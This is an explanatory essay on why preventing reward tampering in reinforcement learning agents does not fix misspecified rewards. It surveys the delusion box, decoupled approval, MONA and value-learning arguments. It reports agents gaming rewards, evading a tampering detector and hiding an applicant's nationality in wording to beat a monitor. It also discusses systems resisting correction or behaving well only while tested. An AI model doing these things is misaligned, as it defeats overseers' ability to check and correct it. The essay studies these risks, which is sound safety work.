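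The third assumption is that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed at the time. A designer might violate this assumption by trying to prevent tampering directly. For example, a bonus for every step on which the weights remain unchanged would give even a TI-ignoring agent a reason to avoid the user. The 2016 paper also points out that punishing all self-modification would prevent useful changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster, and that it may be hard to define a penalty that allows only useful changes.

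Everitt and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that many real settings will not fully satisfy these assumptions. For instance, a reward model that runs on a shared server may not be private, because changing it could affect other programs and users. The designer then has to judge whether the agent could gain anything from those effects.

### The delusion box

Keeping the reward function used for planning fixed does not protect its inputs from tampering. The 2016 paper says that its result does not stop the chess agent from altering the chessboard program to report wins the agent has not earned, which would feed false information to an unchanged utility function.

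Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The environment sends an observation, the box can replace it with another, and the agent receives the result. The agent chooses the program that runs inside the box, so it can make itself observe any reward it likes.

Hibbard sets out their argument that a reinforcement learning agent will use such a box. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, because a working box gives a reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most r × p + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore guaranteed to be better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, this threshold is two-thirds, and exploration can make the agent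 nearly certain that the box exists. Hibbard notes that the argument is not a complete proof.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent will also use the box if it seeks a goal defined by its observations or is rewarded for predicting its next observation. They argued that an agent that seeks knowledge will not use it consistently.

One version of the grid contains a small delusion box, which lets the agent tape fake diamonds to its camera lens. The agent sees only four squares at a time. Each visit to a special square adds one fake diamond to its view, but a fifth fake clears them all. The agent earns the most by adding four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, where every visible square will seem to hold a diamond. In the diagram, the agent's action changes the relationship between the world and the image, which changes the image and raises the reward.

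An agent has less incentive to tamper with a camera it shares with its reward function, because covering the lens with false diamonds also hides the things the agent needs to see. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues (2021) conclude that separate observations strengthen the overall incentive to tamper.

### Rewards based on the full history

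A reward function that receives every action and observation so far can detect the fake diamonds, because the history includes the agent's visits to the square that adds them. Dewey (2011) coined the term observation-utility maximisation for optimising a reward that depends on such a history.

For the grid, Everitt and colleagues describe a reward function that gives reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right, and then stops. This sequence brings the diamond to the goal area, and a detour to collect fake diamonds would end the reward.

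A more useful reward function would use the history to determine whether the task is complete, and leave the agent to find an efficient method. This requires a way to tell reliable observations from falsified ones. It also requires observations that carry information about the task, because a longer history does not help if no sensor can distinguish a diamond from a painted rock.

Full-history rewards do not stop an agent from replacing the reward function, so a designer can combine them with current-reward-function optimisation. The agent then uses its present reward function to score the histories it predicts.

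### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

Hibbard starts by observing that people often judge how things are going by what they believe rather than by what they see. For example, when he can't see or hear his dogs, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears but not what he believes about the dogs.

He therefore proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. An agent that deceives its own sensors does not directly improve the modelled world, and may become less certain about it.

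Hibbard illustrates this with an environment that has three variables, each either true or false. They usually follow a fixed cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one variable takes the opposite value. The agent sees only two of the variables. It can learn that a third exists because two variables have only four combinations, too few to account for a cycle of seven. Its utility at each step is 1 if it correctly states the hidden variable's value and 0 otherwise.

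The agent can also overwrite both of its observations, which gives it a delusion box, but Hibbard proves that it will not. An agent that is 95 percent sure of the hidden value expects a utility of 0.95, while one that can only guess expects 0.5. If the agent overwrites its observations, it may miss one of the irregular changes, and its later estimates will be less accurate. Its model predicts this loss, so it leaves its observations unaltered.

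The proof depends on the environment being partly unpredictable. If the variables followed their cycle perfectly, an agent that had learned the cycle would need no further observations and would have no reason to avoid the box. Hibbard also presents the result as an example and does not prove it for a wider class of agents.

With this approach, the designer has to express the goal before anyone knows what the agent's model will look like. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. The designer has to describe John Smith and his health well enough for the agent to find the corresponding parts of the model it later learns. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent fails or has to keep searching.

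Another difficulty is that the same belief can have different internal representations (Everitt et al., 2021). Suppose one model represents 90 percent confidence in the first option as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that interprets the numbers in a fixed way will encourage the opposite behaviour after the change, even though nothing in the world is different. The agent might change its model deliberately, or the change might come from ordinary further training.

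The same two solutions are proposed for the predictive model as for the reward function. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its current predictive model, or to make sure any change in the model comes with a matching change in the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current model will remain in use, and has no instrumental goal to influence future models, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

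This solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could earn reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent must also have beliefs about the things that matter. In the grid, the agent begins with a clear view and can later remove the fake diamonds, which makes the real ones visible again. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model trained to predict future observations. If the real diamonds could never affect a future observation, representing them would not improve the model's predictions.

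Beliefs are useful because they summarise a long history and contain everything the agent uses to plan, although they add no information to the full history. They can also be combined with TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimisation. Under the assumptions already described, the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or its inputs.

### A test with learning agents

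These designs assume an agent that predicts the future and scores its predictions with an explicit function. Many practical systems instead adjust their estimates of value a little after each experience, so learning from a tampered reward can change what they pursue. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) adapted current-reward-function optimisation to such systems in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*.

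Their program checks an experience before the agent learns from it. If the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicts, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the reward model and value estimates that the agent had before the experience. The agent may learn from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

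One test used a modified version of rocks and diamonds. Diamonds were worth +1 and rocks −1, but a switch changed the observed reward for a rock to +10. The agents first trained in a copy of the grid without the switch. When the switch became available, the ordinary learning agent exploited it, while the modified agent performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues found similar results in six other simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each.

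The comparison with the two copies was not always necessary. In another condition, the researchers froze the reward model after the initial training, before the opportunity to tamper appeared, and let the agent learn from its predictions. This did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. The comparison did help in a task where the frozen model was inaccurate. There, nine of the ten agents with a frozen model did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward.

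Both methods depend on the initial training. In one simple task, the program gave no protection without this training, but as few as 300 training steps were enough to provide it in every run. For most of the grid tasks, the safe training data came from a version of the environment in which the researchers had removed the opportunity to exploit the reward. A designer who does not know how an agent might tamper would find such a version harder to build.

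In another task, which contained a version of the delusion box, an agent had to water tomatoes, but a bucket could make every square look like a watered tomato. The program prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real tomatoes. This agrees with Hibbard's argument that the agent needs a model of the world behind its observations, but it does not show that the agent could have learned one in that task.

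In one variation, the program let the agent learn from an unexpected extra reward that did not interfere with the intended task. But it scores each change by the agent's current estimates, so it might also reject a legitimate correction that reversed what the agent should pursue. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated initial model can entrench bad preferences. None of their tasks included a user who corrected a mistaken reward.

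## Can feedback be collected so that tampering is not reinforced?

An agent that learns by trial and error becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. If pressing a button inflates the feedback, the agent may press it more and more without ever having planned to. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by changing how the agent collects its feedback.

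In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action, asks its supervisor about another, and learns only from the answer. Pressing a button that tampers with the feedback still inflates the answer, but the credit goes to the action the agent asked about.

### Approval and corrupted feedback

The supervisor answers with a score, called approval, that already takes an action's long-term consequences into account. A supervisor of the can-collecting robot might approve of recharging more than searching when the battery is low, because she can foresee that searching could leave the robot needing rescue. The robot then only has to choose the action with the highest approval now, without adding up later rewards. Researchers call this myopic (short-sighted) optimisation.

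Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, provide a model of how such feedback can go wrong, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. It adds questions and unreliable answers to the usual states, actions and rewards. In state s, the agent takes an action a and submits a query k. The supervisor's true feedback is δ(s, k). Meanwhile the action leads to a new state s′, and what reaches the agent is

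observed feedback = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

where c is the corruption function. The model also contains a true reward, but its only role is to evaluate the agent. The designer chooses separately what the agent learns from, which could be rewards, demonstrations or approval.

No learning method can cope with every possible corruption function. If tampering replaces every answer with the same constant, for example, the answers contain no information about what the supervisor wants. Uesato and colleagues therefore restrict their proofs to corruption that adds some amount to the feedback:

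c(s′, k, d) = d + c(s′)

The added amount cannot depend on what the agent asked, though it can depend on what the agent did, because that action helped produce the new state.

### Why the corruption cancels

A person could read a description of each action the agent proposes and score it before the agent carries it out. Even a proposal to tamper would get an uncorrupted score, because the tampering would not have happened yet. But the person would have to be present at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without making the agent wait. The agent samples its action and its query independently from the same policy, so it asks for feedback on actions it might well have taken.

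One version of the method uses policy gradients, which adjust the policy's parameters, θ, a little after each answer:

new θ = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, d is the observed feedback, and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k in state s. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction to move θ to make k more likely. A high d therefore makes the queried action k more likely. Standard policy-gradient learning uses the same formula, except that the queried action is always the one the agent has just taken.

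With additive corruption, d equals δ(s, k) + c(s′), and the average adjustment has two parts:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The first part is what the agent would learn from uncorrupted approval. The second part is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel exactly when averaged over the policy. The proof can separate the corruption from the gradient only because the agent chose its query independently of its action. In standard learning the query is the action itself, so the agent applies the corrupted feedback to the action that corrupted it.

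Take an agent with two actions. "Work" has a true approval of 1, "press the button" has a true approval of 0, and pressing adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. There are four possible observations:

| Action taken | Feedback if the agent asks about working | Feedback if the agent asks about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |

An ordinary learner always asks about the action it took, so it compares 1 for working with 10 for pressing, and learns to press. If a decoupled learner is equally likely to take either action, the answers it receives average (1 + 11)/2 = 6 for working and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 for pressing, so working is still ahead by 1. If it pressed the button nine times in ten, the averages would rise to 10 and 9, and working would still be ahead by 1.

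The cancellation holds only on average. An agent that presses the button while asking about pressing sees a 10 and becomes more likely to press again. Uesato and colleagues ran a problem with the same numbers 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled policy-gradient agent favoured the right action on more than 80 percent of steps in 95 of the runs, while the ordinary policy-gradient agent did so in none. Some agents began so inclined to press the button that they explored too little to learn otherwise. Uesato and colleagues also tested 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. The decoupled agent earned over 80 percent of its approver's true return in all of them, and the ordinary approval agent did so in 35 percent.

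Independent choices are not always enough when the same idea is applied to Q-learning, where the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. As the estimates change, the agent goes through periods in which it mostly presses the button and mostly asks about pressing. Inflated answers therefore keep raising the estimate for pressing, even though no query ever affects the corruption. Weighting each update in inverse proportion to the probability of the query corrects this by keeping frequent questions from dominating. The agent clearly favoured working in 98 of 100 runs with this correction, and in only 15 without it.

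### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* is also the name of a simulator in which agents can physically tamper with their feedback. The simulator has no protected reward channel and represents feedback as the distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional room, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the block from which the simulator measures the distance shifts every later reading.

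In the main task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value written to the blocks and the value read from them ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
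|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on protected true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.

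Approval accounted for most of the improvement in return. With policy gradients, approval alone raised the return from 1.0 to 13.4, and decoupling added only 0.3. The approval agents also received excellent feedback, from a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards no agent could corrupt. Decoupling had a clearer effect on tampering, which fell from 18 to 6 percent. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, but the tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs for every agent except the standard one.

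The ordinary approval agents mostly gathered apples, but tampered when their route took them close to a block. They had no reason to seek one out, because they chose each action only for its immediate feedback. The decoupled agents passed the blocks without exploiting them, even though their approver did not try to rate tampering lower.

Decoupling made little difference to tampering in a second task, in which the agent gathered good objects and avoided bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in at most 3 percent. The researchers think the approval agents rarely tampered because, this time, the approver had been trained to avoid tampering.

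Penalising tampering directly worked badly. The researchers trained a detector on examples and tested it on a standard agent it had not seen before, where it caught every episode with tampering. But when a new agent trained against the detector, the agent eventually learned to turn between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. The penalty gave the agent a reason to find tampering that the detector could not recognise, whereas decoupled approval does not depend on recognising tampering.

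Kumar and colleagues describe their simulator as a valid but incomplete test. Tampering there would be a reason to worry about using an agent in the real world, but an agent that passes may still tamper elsewhere. The simulator's tasks do not require the agent to touch the blocks or know about them, and when the researchers put the blocks too far from the apples, agents never discovered that tampering was possible. By contrast, whatever a personal assistant learned about predicting its user's reactions would also help it influence those reactions.

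### Actions that improve their own ratings

An assistant could also violate the assumption behind the proof. Suppose it persuades its user that persuasion is good for her. She will then answer its questions about persuasion more favorably, but not its questions about booking a train. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

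In the button example, suppose pressing adds 10 only to answers about pressing. If the agent is equally likely to press or work, answers about working average 1 and answers about pressing average 5, so the decoupled agent learns to press. If it pressed only one time in twenty, answers about pressing would average 0.5, and it would still learn to work. The two averages are equal when it presses one time in ten. The researchers suspect that a guarantee may be possible when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they have not proved one.

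With this method, the supervisor also has to score an action without seeing what it would have led to, which may be harder than judging one that the agent carried out. In the experiments, a neural network supplied these scores over roughly 100 million steps, far more scores than people could provide.

### MONA and plans with several steps

The ordinary approval agents avoided most tampering simply because they did not plan for it. *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", builds on this short-sightedness. At each step, its agent maximises only

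r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but its foresight comes from the overseer and not from finding out which plans eventually paid. It has no reason to take a step whose usefulness the overseer cannot see.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy of at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone. The researchers tested it in three environments.

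One is Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can nearly double its reward by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting two boxes in the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original researchers' published data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and collected the extra reward 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent. Agents trained with MONA did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time and never exploited the camera.

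In another environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, for instance because they all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA got a lower measured reward, as expected for an agent that does not optimise the total, but its programs did better on the separate tests. This held across ten training runs of each method.

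In the last environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the wording. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's with suspicion. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

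The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

These exploits include both tampering and misspecification. Blocking the camera is input tampering, but the loan agent's exploit is closer to reward gaming, because the agent left the monitor alone and took advantage of what the monitor didn't detect. MONA reduces both because it removes the agent's reason to prepare for a later reward, regardless of why that reward is wrong.

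### What short-sightedness leaves open

MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming environment, the model could wait until its second turn and write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. A MONA agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, much as the ordinary approval agents in the apple task had reason to tamper when they came across a block.

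A designer can make steps smaller so that less can go wrong within each one. But whether a step is safe depends on the agent, since a very capable agent might do serious harm in a single message.

Approval also has to reflect whether a plan looks good in advance, not how it turned out. In the loan application experiment, the exploit came back when a frozen copy of the agent finished the task and the result was used as approval for the current action. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone when it made the decision. An overseer's approval can range from accepting only steps that would help her finish the task herself to waiting for the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

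This restriction can stop an agent from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved of AlphaGo's Move 37 in advance. The researchers therefore intended MONA for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could usually notice and correct.

In the original Camera Dropbox results, MONA's approval was calculated from a policy already known to behave as intended. Heath replaced this approval with simple classifiers that learned from examples which actions led to intended behaviour and which led to exploits. The best agent trained this way never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points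 out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result leaves open whether learned approval can keep MONA both safe and useful.

Removing the incentive to tamper does not guarantee that an agent won't tamper. A short-sighted agent might block the camera because doing so looked useful for some other reason, and then find that it can get the extra reward. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for exploits, but they could not prove that MONA rules them out.

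### Secure feedback and accurate feedback

The proof for decoupled approval shows that a learner with corrupted feedback makes the same adjustments, on average, as one with uncorrupted feedback. It holds whatever the supervisor approves of. If she mistakenly gave pressing the button a score of 2 and working a score of 1, the corruption would still cancel out and the agent would learn to press the button.

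Kumar and colleagues distinguish secure feedback, which reaches the agent as the supervisor gave it, from accurate feedback, which represents what she wants. They assume that feedback is accurate but not that it is secure, so that they can study tampering by itself. Uesato and colleagues also assume accurate approval, which they could supply in their experiments because they knew the true reward.

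MONA's optimality result has a similar limit. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, the MONA agent behaves optimally, but only according to the reward function the designer wrote.

One of Kumar and colleagues' examples involves both tampering and misspecification. An AI system manages an economy and earns reward for a combination of unemployment, inflation, output and inequality figures. It could tamper by influencing how surveys measure unemployment. In a footnote, they add that even a long list of indicators would probably omit something important, which the system would then be likely to sacrifice. The reward would still omit it even if the surveys were accurate.

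## Why does an agent that never tampers still go wrong?

At the end of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues (2021) concede that although their designs can leave an agent with no reason to tamper, "they still leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function". Everitt and colleagues describe their work as complementary to research on learning rewards from people. They ask how to keep an agent from tampering with a well-designed learning method, and leave the design of that method to others.

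The guarantees against tampering hold for good and bad reward functions alike, so they give a designer no reason to choose one over the other. A stronger proof of the same kind would have the same limitation.

### Guarantees that hold for any reward

A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if that function is private and state-based, but these conditions do not determine which states earn a high reward.

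If a reward function R meets both conditions, so does −R, which reverses the sign of every state's reward, because it depends on the same states and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the guarantee covers an agent that fills the goal area with diamonds, it also covers one that fills the area with rocks. The same is true of TI-considering agents, whose guarantee adds only the condition that the reward function is uninformative.

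Causal influence diagrams show why an agent that never tampers can still go wrong. Changing the reward for a rock from +1 to −1 changes an entry in one node's table but none of the arrows, so any conclusion that follows only from missing arrows is the same for both rewards.

The formal model links the intended reward function to the first implemented one through a probability distribution. Everitt and colleagues place no restriction on this distribution, and they remark that the implemented function may not capture the task perfectly. Their claims about current-reward-function agents would therefore hold even if designers always installed the worst function available.

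Some of their other results do refer to a good reward. Their proof about full-history rewards shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not how to find it. They also discuss agents that learn the intended reward from a user, but this learning depends on how the agent interprets what the user provides.

Everitt and colleagues describe their designs for preventing tampering as robust to any increase in an agent's capability. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm might exploit a slight misspecification in an intricate way that a poorer algorithm would miss. As agents improve, the protection against tampering could hold while the same mistake in the reward does more harm.

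### Four outcomes in one grid

This example builds on the paper's grid of rocks and diamonds. There are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can move all of them into the goal area. The intended reward is +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but the weights start out reversed. In the paper, the user always sets the weights correctly, but the last row of the table adds a case in which the user mistakenly sets both to +1. The rewards are for a single time step after the agent has finished moving things.

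| Agent | Final weights | What it collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers with the weights | Diamond +1, rock +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Protects its initial reward | Diamond −1, rock +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Accepts a correct update | Diamond +1, rock −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts a mistaken update | Diamond +1, rock +1 | Everything | 3 | −1 |

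The agents in the first and last rows end up with the same weights, objects and rewards. The only difference is who changed the diamond weight, the agent itself in the first row and the user in the last. A design that removes the incentive to tamper rules out the first case but has to allow the last, because it cannot let the user change the reward and also guarantee that the user changes it correctly.

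The observed reward exceeds the intended reward by 4 in all three failures. Tampering causes only half of the tampering agent's error. In the other two failures, the observed reward is exactly what the installed reward function should give, so the whole error comes from misspecification. Removing the incentive to tamper therefore left the total error unchanged.

The agent that protects its initial weights earns less of the intended reward than the agent that tampers. This would happen with any number of rocks and diamonds in this grid, because both agents collect all the rocks but only the tampering agent also collects the diamonds. The result is specific to this example, and other kinds of tampering could do far more damage. Still, it shows that preventing tampering does not always improve the outcome when the reward is wrong.

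Only the agent that accepts the correct update does what the designer wanted. Its design made it willing to change, but the user supplied the correct weights.

### The content of the goal

Writers on advanced AI have long treated the question of which goal a system should have as separate from how it could learn one. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) distinguishes three problems: how a system could learn an ultimate goal at all, how to tell from its structure what its goal is, and which goal it ought to have. Even a complete solution to the first two would not determine which goal the system ought to have.

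His example is a system that earns reward for seeing enormous piles of paperclips, and could fool its camera with a photograph. A system that scores the state of the world instead would make real paperclips. Petersen observes that the ultimate goal of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be utterly predictable, but that this would not make the machine less dangerous. Philosophers use the example to show that an AI could in principle pursue any goal, however strange, and nobody expects anyone to build such a machine.

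In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) considers a superintelligent machine told to remove cancerous cells from a human body without harming the person. The stated goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. More intelligence would not fix this, because an agent can understand the purpose behind its goals without pursuing that purpose. Soares observes that people use contraception even when they know that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to reproduction.

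Soares also explains why a goal that omits something important can lead to extreme results. Bill Hibbard, who later designed an agent that leaves its own sensors alone, suggested in 2001 that a machine should learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then produce as much of it as possible. Soares expects such a machine to make vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that look happy. In ordinary life, nearly everything human-shaped that looks happy is a person about two metres tall whose life matters. But Hibbard's goal depends only on the number of such things, and the machine can make the most of them if each one is tiny and has no moral worth.

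Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw. His later design, which bases the agent's reward on accurate beliefs about the world, would not have corrected it. The animatronic figures would really exist, so the agent would count them without deceiving its sensors.

*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) argues against the common reaction that a simple design would make a superintelligent system turn out well. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable and recommends that such a system learn human values in detail. Soares credits him with the thesis that human values are complex and fragile. On this view, no simple principle generates everything people value, and getting one dimension wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of the outcome.

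This thesis is open to dispute, and Soares assumes it without defending it. The LessWrong entry *Complexity of value* bases it on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, but concedes that nobody can establish it definitively without first settling what makes anything valuable. The distinction between tampering and misspecification does not depend on it. Even if one line of code could express everything people value, a designer would still have to find that line, and an agent that never tampers would still follow a wrong one.

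### Repairing the reward over time

A designer may not need the right reward at the start if the agent accepts corrections. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) names two main obstacles to building safe systems: specifying the right objective, and avoiding bad behaviour when the objective does not quite match what the designer intends. Accepting corrections is a way of dealing with the second. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, likewise has separate sections on designs that tolerate errors and on specifying values.

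An agent may resist corrections, so willingness to accept them is valuable. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out that an agent's past values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. Soares applies this to the machine that makes animatronic figures. The machine might predict that more training data would lower its rating of the figures, and so remove its own learning mechanism to keep making them. A TI-ignoring agent would have no such reason to prevent a change to its reward function.

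The repair still works only if someone notices the fault in time, the damage is reversible, and the new reward is right.

Designers often discover faults late. According to *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), in most published cases people observed after training or deployment that a system had found a shortcut. Testing beforehand helps, but Soares argues that designers who overlook something when choosing training examples will probably overlook it when choosing tests.

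A wrong reward can also look right while the system is weak. Petersen quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a superintelligence that measured happiness by the appearance of smiles could fill the space within its reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. A much weaker system with the same reward could get smiles only by pleasing people. Its supervisors would see happy users and nothing to correct until the system could produce smiles some other way.

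Soares adds that a system might pass every test because it knows it is being observed and that passing is its only way out of the testing environment. A TI-ignoring agent has less reason to do this, since it is indifferent to changes in its reward function. But if it could get more reward outside the test than inside, it might still behave well to get out. The guarantee covers only its incentive to influence the reward function, not its incentive to avoid other controls, such as being kept in testing or switched off.

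Delay has a cost even when the correction is perfect. In the grid, the agent receives a reward at every step. Suppose the user corrects the weights after k steps of a run of n steps, and ignore the time the agent takes to move things. It earns an intended reward of −2 on each step before the correction and +1 on each step after it:

total intended reward = −2k + (n − k) = n − 3k

The total is positive only if the correction comes in the first third of the run. That result assumes that the agent can take the rocks out again. It can push objects but not pull them, so a rock in a corner stays there. One such rock would reduce the reward from 1 to 0 on every step after the correction.

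Petersen doubts that designers will be able to correct a superintelligence by trial and error, because he thinks the first error is likely to be the last. He proposes giving such a system many simple goals that together produce a complex and friendly one, and calls the difficulty of finding the right mixture the recipe problem. His doubt concerns hypothetical systems far more capable than their designers. The engineers who trained the CoastRunners boat could change the reward and start again, and repeated correction is a reasonable plan for systems like theirs.

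The user also has to know what to ask for, an assumption built into the paper's grid. Real users may be unsure or mistaken about what they want, and Soares notes that people have poor insight into their own goals. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who arguably wanted happiness all along but misunderstood how to get it. If an assistant had asked him for corrections at the start of the story, he would have sincerely told it to hoard money.

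### Adding a penalty for tampering

Another suggestion is to make the reward function penalise tampering, so that the designer has only one problem to solve. The designer then has to define tampering well enough for a program to recognise it and distinguish it from the user's legitimate corrections.

*SpecRL* (2026), for example, trains language models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program does. A verification tool then tries to prove them. One rule gives zero reward to any answer that alters the program or adds an "assume" statement, which tells the tool to accept something without proof. The researchers needed a second rule for trivial specifications, such as those that state only that true is true or apply only under an impossible condition. Without the second rule, a trivial specification that passes the check could score higher than a serious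 attempt that fails.

The rule against altering the program stops the model from bypassing the task, but a model could obey it perfectly and still write only empty specifications. The rule against trivial specifications corrects this fault in what gets rewarded. Both rules depend on the researchers having thought of the shortcut in advance.

The size of the penalty matters too. In the grid, an agent that tampers observes a reward of 3 at each step, while an agent that accepts the correct update observes 1. A single penalty of 100 for tampering would therefore not deter an agent that expected to collect the extra reward for more than 50 steps. A penalty at every step would only have to be greater than 2, but the agent might escape it by altering the code that imposes it.

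Soares describes how a machine tends to get around each patch to a flawed goal. If it makes animatronic figures, designers may require the happiness to come from real people. If it then drugs people, they may forbid drugs, and it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Each patch closes one route, but the machine still maximises the same quantity, so it takes the nearest route still open. A penalty for known kinds of tampering has the same weakness. In the block simulator, for example, the agent learned to evade the detector.

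Suppose, however, that a designer finds a penalty that works perfectly. The agent never steps on the weight squares or walks around the user, so it meets the user. It then collects either the diamond or everything, depending on whether the user sets the weights correctly. If the user makes a mistake, no penalty applies, because the agent has not tampered. To detect the mistake, the reward function would need a test for wrong weights, and a designer who could write that test could have used it to choose the weights in the first place.

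### Finding faults in a secure reward

Preventing tampering might at least make other faults easier to find. If the observed reward is always what the implemented function should give, an engineer who sees strange behaviour can rule out tampering and examine the function.

Everitt and colleagues mention two properties that would help. First, an engineer can test a reward function by giving it any input and checking the number it returns. The relationship between the world and that input is harder to test, because the engineer would have to put the world into different states. Second, if an agent doesn't tamper with its predictive model, the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable, which makes those beliefs interpretable, at least in principle.

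An engineer who has ruled out tampering still has to work out whether to change the reward or the environment. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which generally need to be replaced, from environments with too few constraints, where designers usually need to fix bugs or enforce rules they took for granted. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together. For instance, the designers of the CoastRunners agent could have rewarded progress around the course or stopped the targets from reappearing.

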